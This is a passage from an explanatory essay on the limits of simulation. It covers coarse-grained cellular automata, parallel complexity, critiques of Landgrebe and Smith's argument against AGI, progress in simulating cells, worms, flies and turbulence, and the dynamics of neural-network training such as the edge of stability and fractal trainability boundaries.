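The other descriptions of Rule 110 have the opposite problem, because the coarse automaton is as complicated as the original. Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 6 of the 128 possible states with blocks of seven cells, and 463 of 2,048 with blocks of eleven, but these reductions lose only details that make no difference later on. They also constructed an automaton that is certainly irreducible and has a nontrivial coarse description. Each of its cells holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. The description ignores the letters, but the digits never depended on them.

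Song and Grochow later searched blocks of up to seven cells. There are roughly 3 × 10³⁸ ways to assign a value to each seven-cell block, too many to try, so their algorithm abandons a choice as soon as it leads to a contradiction. They found 56 further reductions of one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six cells.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that an irreducible system may still have a predictable theory if we ask only coarse-grained questions. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) goes much further and concludes that irreducibility does not hamper any natural or social science with empirical foundations. It cites Rule 110 as a case that became "a much simpler predictable system". That case cannot support such a broad claim, since the simpler system predicts only the absence of a pattern. The lattice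 gas is better evidence, because the equations for its averages predict things that engineers want to know. Whether an economy has equally useful averages is an empirical question that theorems about automata cannot answer.

### Would more processors help?

A parallel computer can update all the cells of an automaton at once, but it still has to carry out the steps one after another, so a million steps take a million rounds. Some calculations need far fewer rounds. For example, half a million processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

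Computer scientists ordinarily call a problem easy if it is in the class P, which means one processor can solve it in time that grows as a fixed power of the input's size, n. The class NC contains the problems that many processors can solve in time that grows only as a power of log n, if the number of processors grows as a power of n (Aaronson, 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). Predicting Rule 90 is in NC because the rule has a shortcut.

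A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel procedure can translate every problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give fast parallel methods for all of P. Working out the output of a logic circuit is P-complete. Predicting a cell in the Game of Life after a number of steps comparable to the width of the pattern is also P-complete, because gliders can form any circuit. Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete too.

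Moore and Mats Nordahl showed in 1997 that it also holds for lattice gases, including a version of the six-direction gas that flows like a fluid. Unless P and NC are the same class, no parallel computer can predict the exact positions of the particles after t steps in time that grows only as a power of log t. The six-direction gas's averages obey a short equation, so we can't infer much about how hard it is to predict the flow from how hard it is to predict every particle.

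Nobody has proved that P and NC differ. Most computer scientists believe they do, mainly because decades of work have failed to find a fast parallel method for any P-complete problem. Such failure is evidence, but it can mislead. Aaronson reports that in June 2026 five researchers found a fast parallel method, without random numbers, for pairing off two groups of people according to who is willing to pair with whom. The only fast parallel methods known since the 1980s had relied on random numbers. The pairing problem was not known to be P-complete, so the discovery doesn't provide fast parallel methods for the rest of P.

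### An assumption that fell

A stronger warning came in October 2026 with the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had used it since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard. An OpenAI model found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

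The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the results derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but are not necessarily false. Each would need a new argument. A simulation result that assumes P and NC differ would lose its support in the same way if that assumption proved false. The undecidability results don't face this risk because they don't rest on any unproved assumption of this kind.

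The refutation does not help settle whether P and NC differ. It concerns how long 3-SAT takes on a single processor. The new algorithms still take longer than any fixed power of n, and they don't turn step-by-step calculations into parallel ones. A proof that P and NC differ does not seem close. In November 2026 AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ, but according to Fortnow in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. It does not even rule out circuits of moderate size that count the solutions of 3-SAT in about (log n)² rounds, although this counting problem is at least as hard as anything in P. Even a proof that P and NP differ, which Fortnow in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) does not expect in this lifetime, would not by itself separate P from NC.

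Even if P and NC turned out to be equal, it might make no practical difference to simulation. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every choice on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. A fast parallel method for P-complete problems could be equally useless at the sizes people simulate.

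## Can complex systems such as brains be simulated?

The undecidability results in physics concern infinite grids and infinitely precise particles. A brain is finite and noisy, so these results don't settle whether a computer could simulate one. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that a computer could not, because human intelligence belongs to a complex system and no mathematical model of such a system can be good enough to reproduce it in software. The physicist David Deutsch, by contrast, proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could simulate any physical process.

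### The argument that brains are too complex

Slightly simplified, the premises are:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to build such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
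5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

If all five are true, AGI is impossible, by which Landgrebe and Smith mean that it will never exist. They compare it to a perpetual motion machine and say that nobody will ever engineer a system with even the general abilities of a crow. They had already made the same claim about bees in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021).

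The argument depends mainly on premise 4. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as cars or the planets in their orbits, which people can predict almost exactly. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) summarises the seven properties they ascribe to complex systems. The examples in the last column suggest that none of the seven prevents useful simulation by itself.

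| Property | What Landgrebe and Smith mean by it | Something people simulate that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | New parts and new kinds of interaction appear, and old ones vanish | Populations in which mutation creates new variants |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of parts interact in different ways | The chemistry of a cell |
| Force overlay | All four fundamental forces of physics act together | The Sun |
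| Non-ergodic behaviour | Averaging over the possible states does not predict what the system does over time | A magnet below its critical temperature, which stays mostly "up" or mostly "down" |
| Drivenness | An outside source of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium | The atmosphere |
| Context-dependence | The surroundings change the parts and how they interact | A bacterium that switches genes on and off as its food changes |
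| Chaos | Small differences in the starting state lead to large ones later | A pendulum that something pushes at regular intervals |

The Sun is a good test of force overlay. Detectors found fewer neutrinos than solar models predicted, but the models were right, and physicists had to revise their theory of neutrinos.

Simon reads the argument charitably, as being about systems with all seven properties. Landgrebe and Smith have since told their critics that any one of the seven is enough to make a system complex. That makes premise 4 much harder to defend, because the pushed pendulum would then count as complex, and a short equation predicts nearly everything about it except its exact position far in the future.

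In their 2021 paper, they also concede that a steam engine is a logic system if one considers only its main function, and a complex system if one includes the energy lost in its boiler. This seems right, but it leaves a gap in their argument. If an engine's function can be predicted even though its boiler's behaviour cannot, it might be possible to model a brain's ability to reason or hold a conversation without being able to model its chemistry.

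In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Landgrebe and Smith keep their core argument and add a chapter on the limits of physics, a discussion of practical know-how, and material applying the argument to large language models.

### Which premise fails?

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that nobody can model the brain with present mathematics. They say they mean the kind of impossibility Turing proved for the halting problem, but they offer no such proof. Instead they argue that each known type of model fails, and cite Feynman and Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary mathematical advance. Physicists before Newton could have argued the same way that nobody would ever have the mathematics to understand motion. Rapaport also notes that the complex systems textbook Landgrebe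 and Smith rely on rejects the view that such systems are incomprehensible.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that the limit lies in human mathematical skill, which can capture only regularities and almost certainly has biological roots. This is hard to reconcile with their book, where they say that the obstacle comes from mathematics itself, not from any shortcoming of human brains. The reply also weakens their conclusion, because a limit on the equations people can write down does not obviously limit what a training algorithm can find.

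Rapaport's other objection is that a machine doesn't have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want mathematical proof that a self-driving car is reliable, but human drivers offer no such proof, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith answered that perfection plays no part in their argument. In their view, nobody has any idea how to model even a parrot looking for food, at any level of exactness. This answers the charge of perfectionism, but it doesn't show that nobody will ever work out how to do it, which their argument requires.

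Premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because people can build things whose behaviour they cannot predict. Saba, in *AI without Fear*, gives the example of programs that rewrite themselves as they run. No general method predicts what these programs will do, yet any computer can execute them. The same is true of the Game of Life, which Simon uses to argue against another claim in the book, that a computer is itself a logic system and so can only model logic systems.

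Landgrebe and Smith replied that a program like this only produces output that resembles a complex system in some respects. That is a fair point about a simulated storm, which doesn't make anything wet. Rapaport thinks cognition may be different because it processes information. A simulated calculator does add numbers, and a simulation of reasoning might likewise be actual reasoning.

Premise 2 is the least plausible. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Engineers train a language model by choosing a network and a loss function, then using gradient descent to find the weights. They do not start from a model of the brain or from equations that predict what people will say. Landgrebe and Smith reject alternatives to emulation, including machine learning, because they think no training data could be representative enough.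 Their case against AGI therefore depends on an empirical claim about data.

### Would the argument rule out people too?

People cope with complex systems such as the weather, markets and one another without accurate models of any of them. Simon reconstructs an argument from the 2021 paper that uses this fact to conclude that the brain is not a computer. The argument's other premises are that a computer could cope with complex systems only by modelling them adequately, and that no computer can do so.

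Simon replies that the answer depends on what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models of these systems, people don't cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, and most investors fail to beat the market. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, such as packing both suntan lotion and an umbrella, people do cope, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, adds that imperfect computer models are arguably the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes.

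Landgrebe and Smith accepted that the reconstructed argument is flawed, but said that it is not their argument. They hold that human intelligence is universal, meaning that people can apply it to any subject, place or time, and that only a complex system could have such intelligence. This states their conclusion, but does not give an example of an intellectual task that people can do and computation could not, which is what Simon found missing.

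Simon also points out that approximation often succeeds. Landgrebe and Smith give the motion of three or more bodies under gravity as an example of mathematical impossibility, since no general formula solves it. But by calculating the motion step by step, NASA steered a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres wide and 7 million miles away.

### The claim that a computer can simulate anything

In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader cites the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle as a reason to doubt the book. The ordinary Church–Turing thesis is that Turing machines can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Deutsch extended it to nature: under his principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He stated the principle for quantum computers because a machine that works in separate steps cannot exactly copy the continuous quantities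 of classical physics.

The principle is a conjecture about the laws of nature, and a single uncomputable physical process would refute it. Current quantum theory supports the principle. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any quantum system whose parts each interact with only a few neighbours. Physicists lack a complete theory of gravity, so they can't check the principle for every physical process. But nobody has found an uncomputable process in the brain, and if the principle is right, no law of nature prevents a computer from reproducing what a brain does.

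Even if a brain can be simulated in principle, doing so in practice is much harder, most obviously because of the computing resources required. In general, an ordinary computer has to store 2ⁿ numbers to simulate n two-state quantum particles exactly. For 300 particles this is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A coarse-grained model avoids most of this computation, but researchers have to find out which details it can leave out.

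The principle also assumes that someone already has the right program, with the right numbers in it. A simulated brain needs the strength of every connection, which no computer can work out without measurements of something that depends on it. The simulation also needs a starting state, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly, and even in a classical chaotic system, measurement errors soon make forecasts of a trajectory unreliable. More computing power helps with the program but does little to determine the connection strengths or the starting state.

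### Turbulence: a known equation and a huge cost

Turbulence makes it fairly easy to distinguish the amount of computation a simulation needs from gaps in our knowledge of the system, because engineers know the equation for an ordinary fluid and can measure its viscosity. Landgrebe and Smith call turbulence one of the simplest complex systems and treat it as an example of mathematical failure.

The Reynolds number compares a fluid's tendency to keep moving with the drag of its viscosity:

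Re = UL/ν

where U is the speed of the flow, L its width and ν the viscosity. In a turbulent flow, large eddies break up into smaller ones until viscosity smooths them out, at a size of roughly L/Re^(3/4). To resolve every eddy, a simulation needs grid points about that close together, so it needs on the order of Re^(3/4) points in each direction. In three dimensions the total is

N ∝ Re^(9/4)

Raising the Reynolds number tenfold therefore requires about 178 (10^(9/4)) times as many grid points. The time steps must also be shorter, so the total work rises about a thousandfold.

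In 1987 Kim, Moin and Moser simulated flow between two flat walls on a grid of about 4 million points, and most of the averages agreed well with experiments. By 2025 a group led by P. K. Yeung had used the Frontier supercomputer to simulate turbulence in a cube with 32,768 points along each side, or 35 trillion in all. Computers still can't simulate every eddy around an airliner, which Philippe Spalart estimated in 2000 would take about 10¹⁶ points and become possible around 2080.

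Aircraft designers use averaged models instead. One common type calculates only the average flow and approximates the effect of the eddies with a formula fitted to experiments. About ten million points can be enough for a wing. Such models usually predict an airliner's drag at cruising speed to within a few per cent. They are much less reliable near a stall, when the air separates from the wing, because the formula no longer describes the eddies well. Another type, which needs more computation, calculates the large eddies and approximates only the small ones, which helps in many of these cases.

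The estimate of the smallest eddy comes from a theory that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941. Landgrebe and Smith write that researchers had to abandon the hopes it raised. The theory isn't exact, and rare violent events depart from it noticeably. But it predicts quite accurately how the energy of a turbulent flow divides among eddies of different sizes, in both wind tunnels and tidal channels. Mathematics can therefore describe important features of turbulence, even though simulating it can take more computing power than anyone has.

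### A bacterium with 493 genes

Missing data limit simulations of living cells more than computing power does. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first model of a whole cell, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. They linked 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA and making proteins, and ran them together in steps of one second. The model correctly predicted whether the bacterium could survive the loss of a gene in 79 per cent of cases. Answering "essential" every time would have done roughly as well, because an earlier experiment had found about four in five of the bacterium's protein-coding genes to be essential.

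Later work has concentrated on JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome researchers cut down to 493 genes. In 2022 Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues simulated its metabolism and the reading of its genes, but the version that tracked the molecules' positions covered only the first 20 minutes of the cell's life. In work posted in 2025, they simulated a complete cycle of about 100 minutes in three dimensions, from growth to division. The model came close to the measured doubling time and several other measured averages, such as how long messenger RNA lasts.

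Each run includes chance events, so every simulated cell is different, as real sister cells are. Researchers use the model to predict the spread of behaviour in a population, not to forecast one particular cell. Many of its reaction rates come from other species or from fitting, and nobody knows what roughly 90 of the genes do. A process that depends on those genes could be missing from the model without anyone noticing, especially in conditions unlike the ones used to build it. These gaps are serious, but experiments can close them. A bacterium has most of the seven properties in the table, so being able to predict its growth and division at all counts against premise 4.

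### A worm with 302 neurons

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. The Astral Codex Ten review cites the worm as evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's side, since four decades later nobody can fully simulate it. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, began trying in 2011 and has not finished.

The wiring map leaves out most of what a simulation needs. It shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another, and sometimes not whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch.

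Fitting a model to recordings can partly make up for this. In 2024 a Chinese group published BAAIWorm, which combines detailed models of 136 of the worm's neurons with a simulated body in water. They adjusted the connections until the correlations between the simulated neurons' activity roughly matched those in recordings from real worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. The model leaves out more than half of the neurons and most of what worms do, such as learning and laying eggs.

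Recordings alone may not determine the missing numbers either. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. A model with the wrong connection could fit the recordings perfectly but fail to predict what happens when someone switches one neuron off. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend disturbing neurons deliberately in experiments and judging emulations by how well they predict the results.

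### From the fly to the human brain

The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in October 2024, contains about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, and colleagues used it to build a model of more than 125,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. All the simulated neurons have the same electrical properties, and the model has only one free parameter, the overall strength of the connections.

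The model worked surprisingly well, and roughly nine in ten of the predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check were correct. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They used the model to identify cells along this path, and later experiments confirmed that those cells were involved. They also used it to trace a circuit by which flies clean their antennae. But unlike a real brain, the simulated one is inactive until someone stimulates it. It also lacks hunger, learning and the slower chemical signals that change how a fly responds from one hour to the next.

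Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues (2024) gave a neural network the connections from a wiring map of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion, without using any recordings of neural activity. The responses of the trained network's neurons agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Knowing what a circuit is for can evidently replace some of the missing measurements.

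In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain model controlled only part of this lifelike movement. It sent a few high-level signals, such as which way to turn, and separately trained controllers computed the leg movements.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle at this scale. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single graphics processor can run a nervous system the size of an insect's, and large clusters have run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain. These larger networks don't reproduce any actual person's brain, because nobody has the data needed to do that.

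The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Mapping also destroys the brain, so researchers have to record its activity beforehand, and no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons. Nobody knows which details matter. A good emulation may need only the neurons and their connections, or it may also have to include hormones, supporting cells and individual proteins.

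### Copying a brain, imitating brains, and matching their abilities

"Simulating a brain" can mean at least three things. One is to predict exactly what a particular brain will do. Another is to build a model that behaves as that kind of brain typically does. The most modest is to build something with the same abilities, regardless of how it works inside.

Simon explains the difference between the first two with hurricanes. No model can predict far in advance exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit. It is much easier to simulate hurricanes that form, grow and move as real ones do. Simon grants that an individual brain may be as unpredictable as an individual storm. If so, a digital copy of a person would sooner or later make different choices from the original, at least when a decision was finely balanced, but it could still be a good example of a human-like mind.

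Some evidence suggests that individual brains are unpredictable in this way. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues made single neurons in a rat's cortex fire one extra time, and estimated from the effect on other neurons that such a disturbance would quickly change the detailed pattern of firing. They concluded that the cortex probably relies on average firing rates, because the exact pattern is too fragile to carry much information. If they are right, a simulation could not predict every spike for long, but it would not need to in order to reproduce what the brain does.

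Digital immortality is the hardest case, because it requires a copy of one particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the person's style and opinions, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary did not mention. A diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. They call such a model a simulation, because it matches outputs without reproducing their causes, and reserve "emulation" for one that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes. Simon doubts that imperfect copying settles whether a person could survive being uploaded, because people also change over time without ceasing to exist.

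A machine might match a brain's abilities without copying the brain exactly. Simon compares AGI to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but were still used to make music. To show that machines cannot be intelligent, one would have to show that intelligence depends on the details they fail to copy.

Landgrebe and Smith draw a conclusion about abilities from evidence that is mostly about predicting an individual system. Enthusiasts for universal simulation make a different mistake when they assume that, because a suitable program exists in principle, they are close to having one. Today's models of worms and flies reproduce some typical behaviour, but they have not copied any individual and do not yet match all the abilities of either animal.

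### What Landgrebe and Smith predicted about conversation

Landgrebe and Smith's most testable prediction, made in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), is that no machine will ever be able to hold a conversation, which they argued it must do to count as generally intelligent. They named three "insurmountable hurdles": human dialogue doesn't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, it varies too much for anyone to collect enough training data, and much of what speakers mean is never put into words, so a machine cannot learn it from the words alone.

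In 2021 they added that a system trained on recorded conversations would soon fail in a way no human would, and that chatbots still could not smoothly book a room or a flight. *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes that the book appeared in August 2022, only a few months before ChatGPT was released.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat by text for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, then decide which was the human. People picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a human-like persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, without such instructions, 21 per cent of the time, so the result depended heavily on how the model was told to behave.

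Five minutes is a short test. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reviews several such experiments and notes that people with more experience of language models are better at spotting them. It also distinguishes passing for a human from passing for a particular person. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes continuing disagreement about whether language models have passed the Turing test and what passing would prove. Landgrebe and Smith did not regard Turing's original version as a useful criterion.

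Landgrebe and Smith proposed as their criterion a machine that can talk about an open-ended range of topics without people having to make a special effort because it is a machine. By 2026 language models do this routinely. People discuss their work, health and personal problems with them at length, in speech as well as text, and AI agents can search for a flight and book it. Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to keep missing puns and to answer cries for help with routine questions. Current models usually explain puns correctly and recognise emergencies. They still make mistakes, including some that no person would make, but the prediction that machines could not hold general conversations has failed.

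Landgrebe and Smith do not accept this. In their reply to critics, they said nothing had changed since the book, because language models compute likely continuations and do not understand anything. Whether or not that is true, it addresses a different question from the one they asked in 2019, when they explicitly set aside whether machines could be conscious and asked only whether machines could interpret complex texts and take part in dialogue.

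They also repeated that training data could never be sufficient, since after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn to add. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, yet a child who has learned the method by practising on a few hundred small sums can add any of them. People also learn to talk from a limited number of conversations. The number of possible cases matters much less than how much they have in common, and language evidently has enough regularity for a network to learn it from a finite sample.

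AI's proof of the percolation inequality and its algorithm for 3-SAT were both new in 2026, so neither can have been in the training data. They are counterexamples to the related claim that a language model can respond only to prompts about what it was trained on.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim about crows is harder to judge. A crow has to find food, avoid cats and build a nest in places it has never seen, and no robot yet does all of that. But they use the same premises against a mechanical crow as they used against a machine that can hold a conversation, and because that earlier prediction failed, there is reason to doubt this one.

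## How neural network training behaves as a dynamical system

Conversational language models are trained by gradient descent, which, like the logistic map, applies one rule repeatedly. The step size η, also called the learning rate, corresponds to the map's growth rate r. A training run can therefore converge, oscillate or diverge, and researchers know a good deal about which of these will happen.

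### Gradient descent as an iterated map

Suppose the network has a single weight w and the loss is a parabola, L = ½hw², where h is the curvature. The slope is hw, so one step gives

w' = w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

The error shrinks if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if h is above 2/η. When there are many weights, the loss curves by different amounts in different directions. Each of the main directions follows its own copy of the rule, so the most curved direction limits the step size for all of them. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the error in the more curved direction by −0.8 and the error in the flatter direction by 0.91, so both errors shrink. At η = 0.11, the multiplier in the more curved direction is −1.2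 and training diverges, even though the error in the flatter direction shrinks slightly faster than before.

Real losses are not parabolas, and this changes what happens when the learning rate η exceeds the stability limit. For example, L = w³/3 − w²/2 has a minimum at w = 1 with curvature 1. Gradient descent on it is w' = (1 + η)w − ηw², which becomes the logistic map with r = 1 + η when w is measured in units of (1 + η)/η. The rule for parabolas gives a limit of η = 2, or r = 3, where the first period doubling occurs. Chaos first appears at about η = 2.57, and above η = 3 gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point.

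A step size above 2/h doesn't necessarily make training diverge. In this example, it prevents the weight from settling at the minimum, but training works better than this in real networks.

### The edge of stability

The sharpness of a loss is its largest curvature in any direction. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues tracked it while training networks on images, using the whole training set at every step. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of one network rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. With ordinary steps of size η, it rose only to 2/η, which is 200 at η = 0.01, and then hovered there. The weights began to bounce along the steepest direction in growing swings, and the loss rose for a while, as would happen on a parabola with curvature above 2/η. But training didn't diverge, and over longer periods the loss kept falling. They called this regime the edge of stability. When they cut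 the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit of 300.

Alex Damian and colleagues soon found out why such runs survive. Two numbers are enough to show the mechanism, in a simplified version of an example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*. Picture the loss as a valley, with x the distance from its floor and y its sharpness, and let the floor slope gently down towards sharper places: L = ½yx² − εy, with ε small. Gradient descent gives

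x' = (1 − ηy)x

y' = y + ηε − ½ηx²

While x is tiny, y rises slowly, by ηε per step. Once y passes 2/η, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. When x² exceeds 2ε, the last term outweighs the one before it, y falls below 2/η, and the swings in x shrink again. In this simplified version the cycle never dies out. Berthier's full example has two more terms, one of which damps the cycle.

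The exact path is hard to predict, and it is often chaotic when several directions reach the limit together, which is common. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) therefore averages over the swings. In the two-number example, y can stay at its limit only if the average of x² is 2ε. Similar reasoning determines the strength of the swings in a real network and gives a smooth equation for the averaged weights, called the central flow. This flow stayed close to the real weights over thousands of steps and accurately predicted the smoothed loss. The method coarse-grains over time instead of space.

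Their derivation was informal. Berthier obtained the same equation by letting ε shrink towards zero, also without a full proof. The calculation separates three timescales. If ε is 0.0001, a swing takes about one step, the cycle of rising and falling sharpness takes on the order of a hundred steps, and the drift along the valley takes on the order of ten thousand. Because these timescales are so far apart, the average follows its own law, as the flow of a fluid does. *Edge Flow* (2026) also tracks the cycle and reproduces how sharpness overshoots the limit before settling.

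Nobody fully understands why sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that it rises only when it starts below the level at which it would stabilise.

Language-model training differs from these experiments in using a random batch of examples at each step and a method, such as AdamW, that adapts the step size for each weight. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 language-model runs, with 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation, corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, and simulated further training at various step sizes. At many checkpoints the simulation diverged at step sizes just above the one in use, while the real run remained stable. The edge of stability is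 therefore common in language models too, but it was absent when batches were small and disappeared after a large enough cut in the step size, which most training schedules make towards the end.

### A fractal boundary

Much larger steps do make training fail. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024), the network had 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 neurons and 272 weights. Sohl-Dickstein gave each of the two layers of weights its own learning rate and trained the network once for every point on a grid of the two rates, always from the same initial weights and on the same data. Colouring each point by whether training converged or diverged gives a picture much like the Mandelbrot set.

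The boundary showed new detail at every magnification, over more than ten orders of magnitude, up to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. Most experimental reports of fractals in nature cover fewer than two. The fractal dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98 across six variants of the experiment, including one with no nonlinear units, one with random batches and one with a single training example. Sohl-Dickstein notes that other parts of the boundary must be smooth. If the first layer barely learns, for instance, the problem reduces to linear regression, whose behaviour is known exactly.

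It takes very little to produce such a boundary. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, ran gradient descent on a parabola with a ripple:

L = w² + A cos(2πw/b)

The learning rates at which training switched between success and failure formed a fractal once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss function concave somewhere. This happens when A/b² exceeds 1/(2π²), or about 0.05, where A is the ripple's height and b is the distance between ripples. With ripples 0.1 apart, a height of about 0.0005 is enough.

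These were numerical experiments, but Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, have since proved results for a related problem, finding two vectors whose product equals a given number. They derived the exact largest step size that works from almost any starting point. The region of successful starting points has a smooth edge, but arbitrarily small changes to a starting point on that edge can lead to solutions of very different sizes. When they added the usual penalty on large weights, the edge became fractal. Smaller steps gave stable behaviour.

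Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the grid experiment with a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network had 95,973 weights and learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. The map showed a stable region surrounded by an intricate border, with dimensions between 1.54 and 1.98. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a run counted as converged if its loss met certain thresholds, so the border partly separates good runs from mediocre ones. Outcomes scattered at random around a threshold would also give a dimension near 2. One of Sohl-Dickstein's images took almost 17 million training runs, so nobody is likely to make such a map for a large model soon.

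For someone choosing a learning rate, the dimension matters only near the boundary. By the rule for fractal basins, a dimension of 1.98 means that halving the share of settings there whose outcome is uncertain would require specifying the settings about 10¹⁵ times more precisely. Well inside the stable region, a small change in the settings makes little difference to whether training succeeds.

Staying well away from the boundary can slow training because, as Sohl-Dickstein points out, the settings that train fastest usually lie close to it. This drawback may be modest for language models. Cai and colleagues found that learning rates well above the best range gave a higher final loss without making training collapse. The best setting in their runs was therefore some way below the point of failure, so an engineer could leave a margin.

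### Order and chaos in an untrained network

Whether a deep network can learn at all also depends on its initial weights, and here theory makes predictions that engineers can use before training starts. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, treated the layers of a network as the time steps of a dynamical system. They drew the weights at random with variance σ²/N, where N is the number of neurons in a layer, and followed two similar inputs from layer to layer. In wide networks, each layer multiplies the squared difference between the two by about

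χ = σ² × (average squared slope of the neurons' response)

If χ is below 1, the network is in an ordered phase, where all inputs end up looking the same. If χ is above 1, the network is chaotic, and nearly identical inputs end up very different. The logarithm of χ acts as a Lyapunov exponent. Over 100 layers, a χ of 0.9 shrinks the squared difference between two inputs to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a χ of 1.1 would multiply it by almost 14,000 if it stayed small enough for the formula to hold.

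Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that the same factor, χ, governs the gradients, which travel backwards through the network during training. In the ordered phase the gradients vanish before they reach the early layers, and in the chaotic phase they explode. Differences between inputs survive for a typical depth ξ, which is −1/ln χ in the ordered phase. This depth grows without limit as χ approaches 1, like the correlation length at a critical point. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two sets of images and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ on both. That limit is about 57 layers when χ = 0.9 and about 600 when χ = 0.99.

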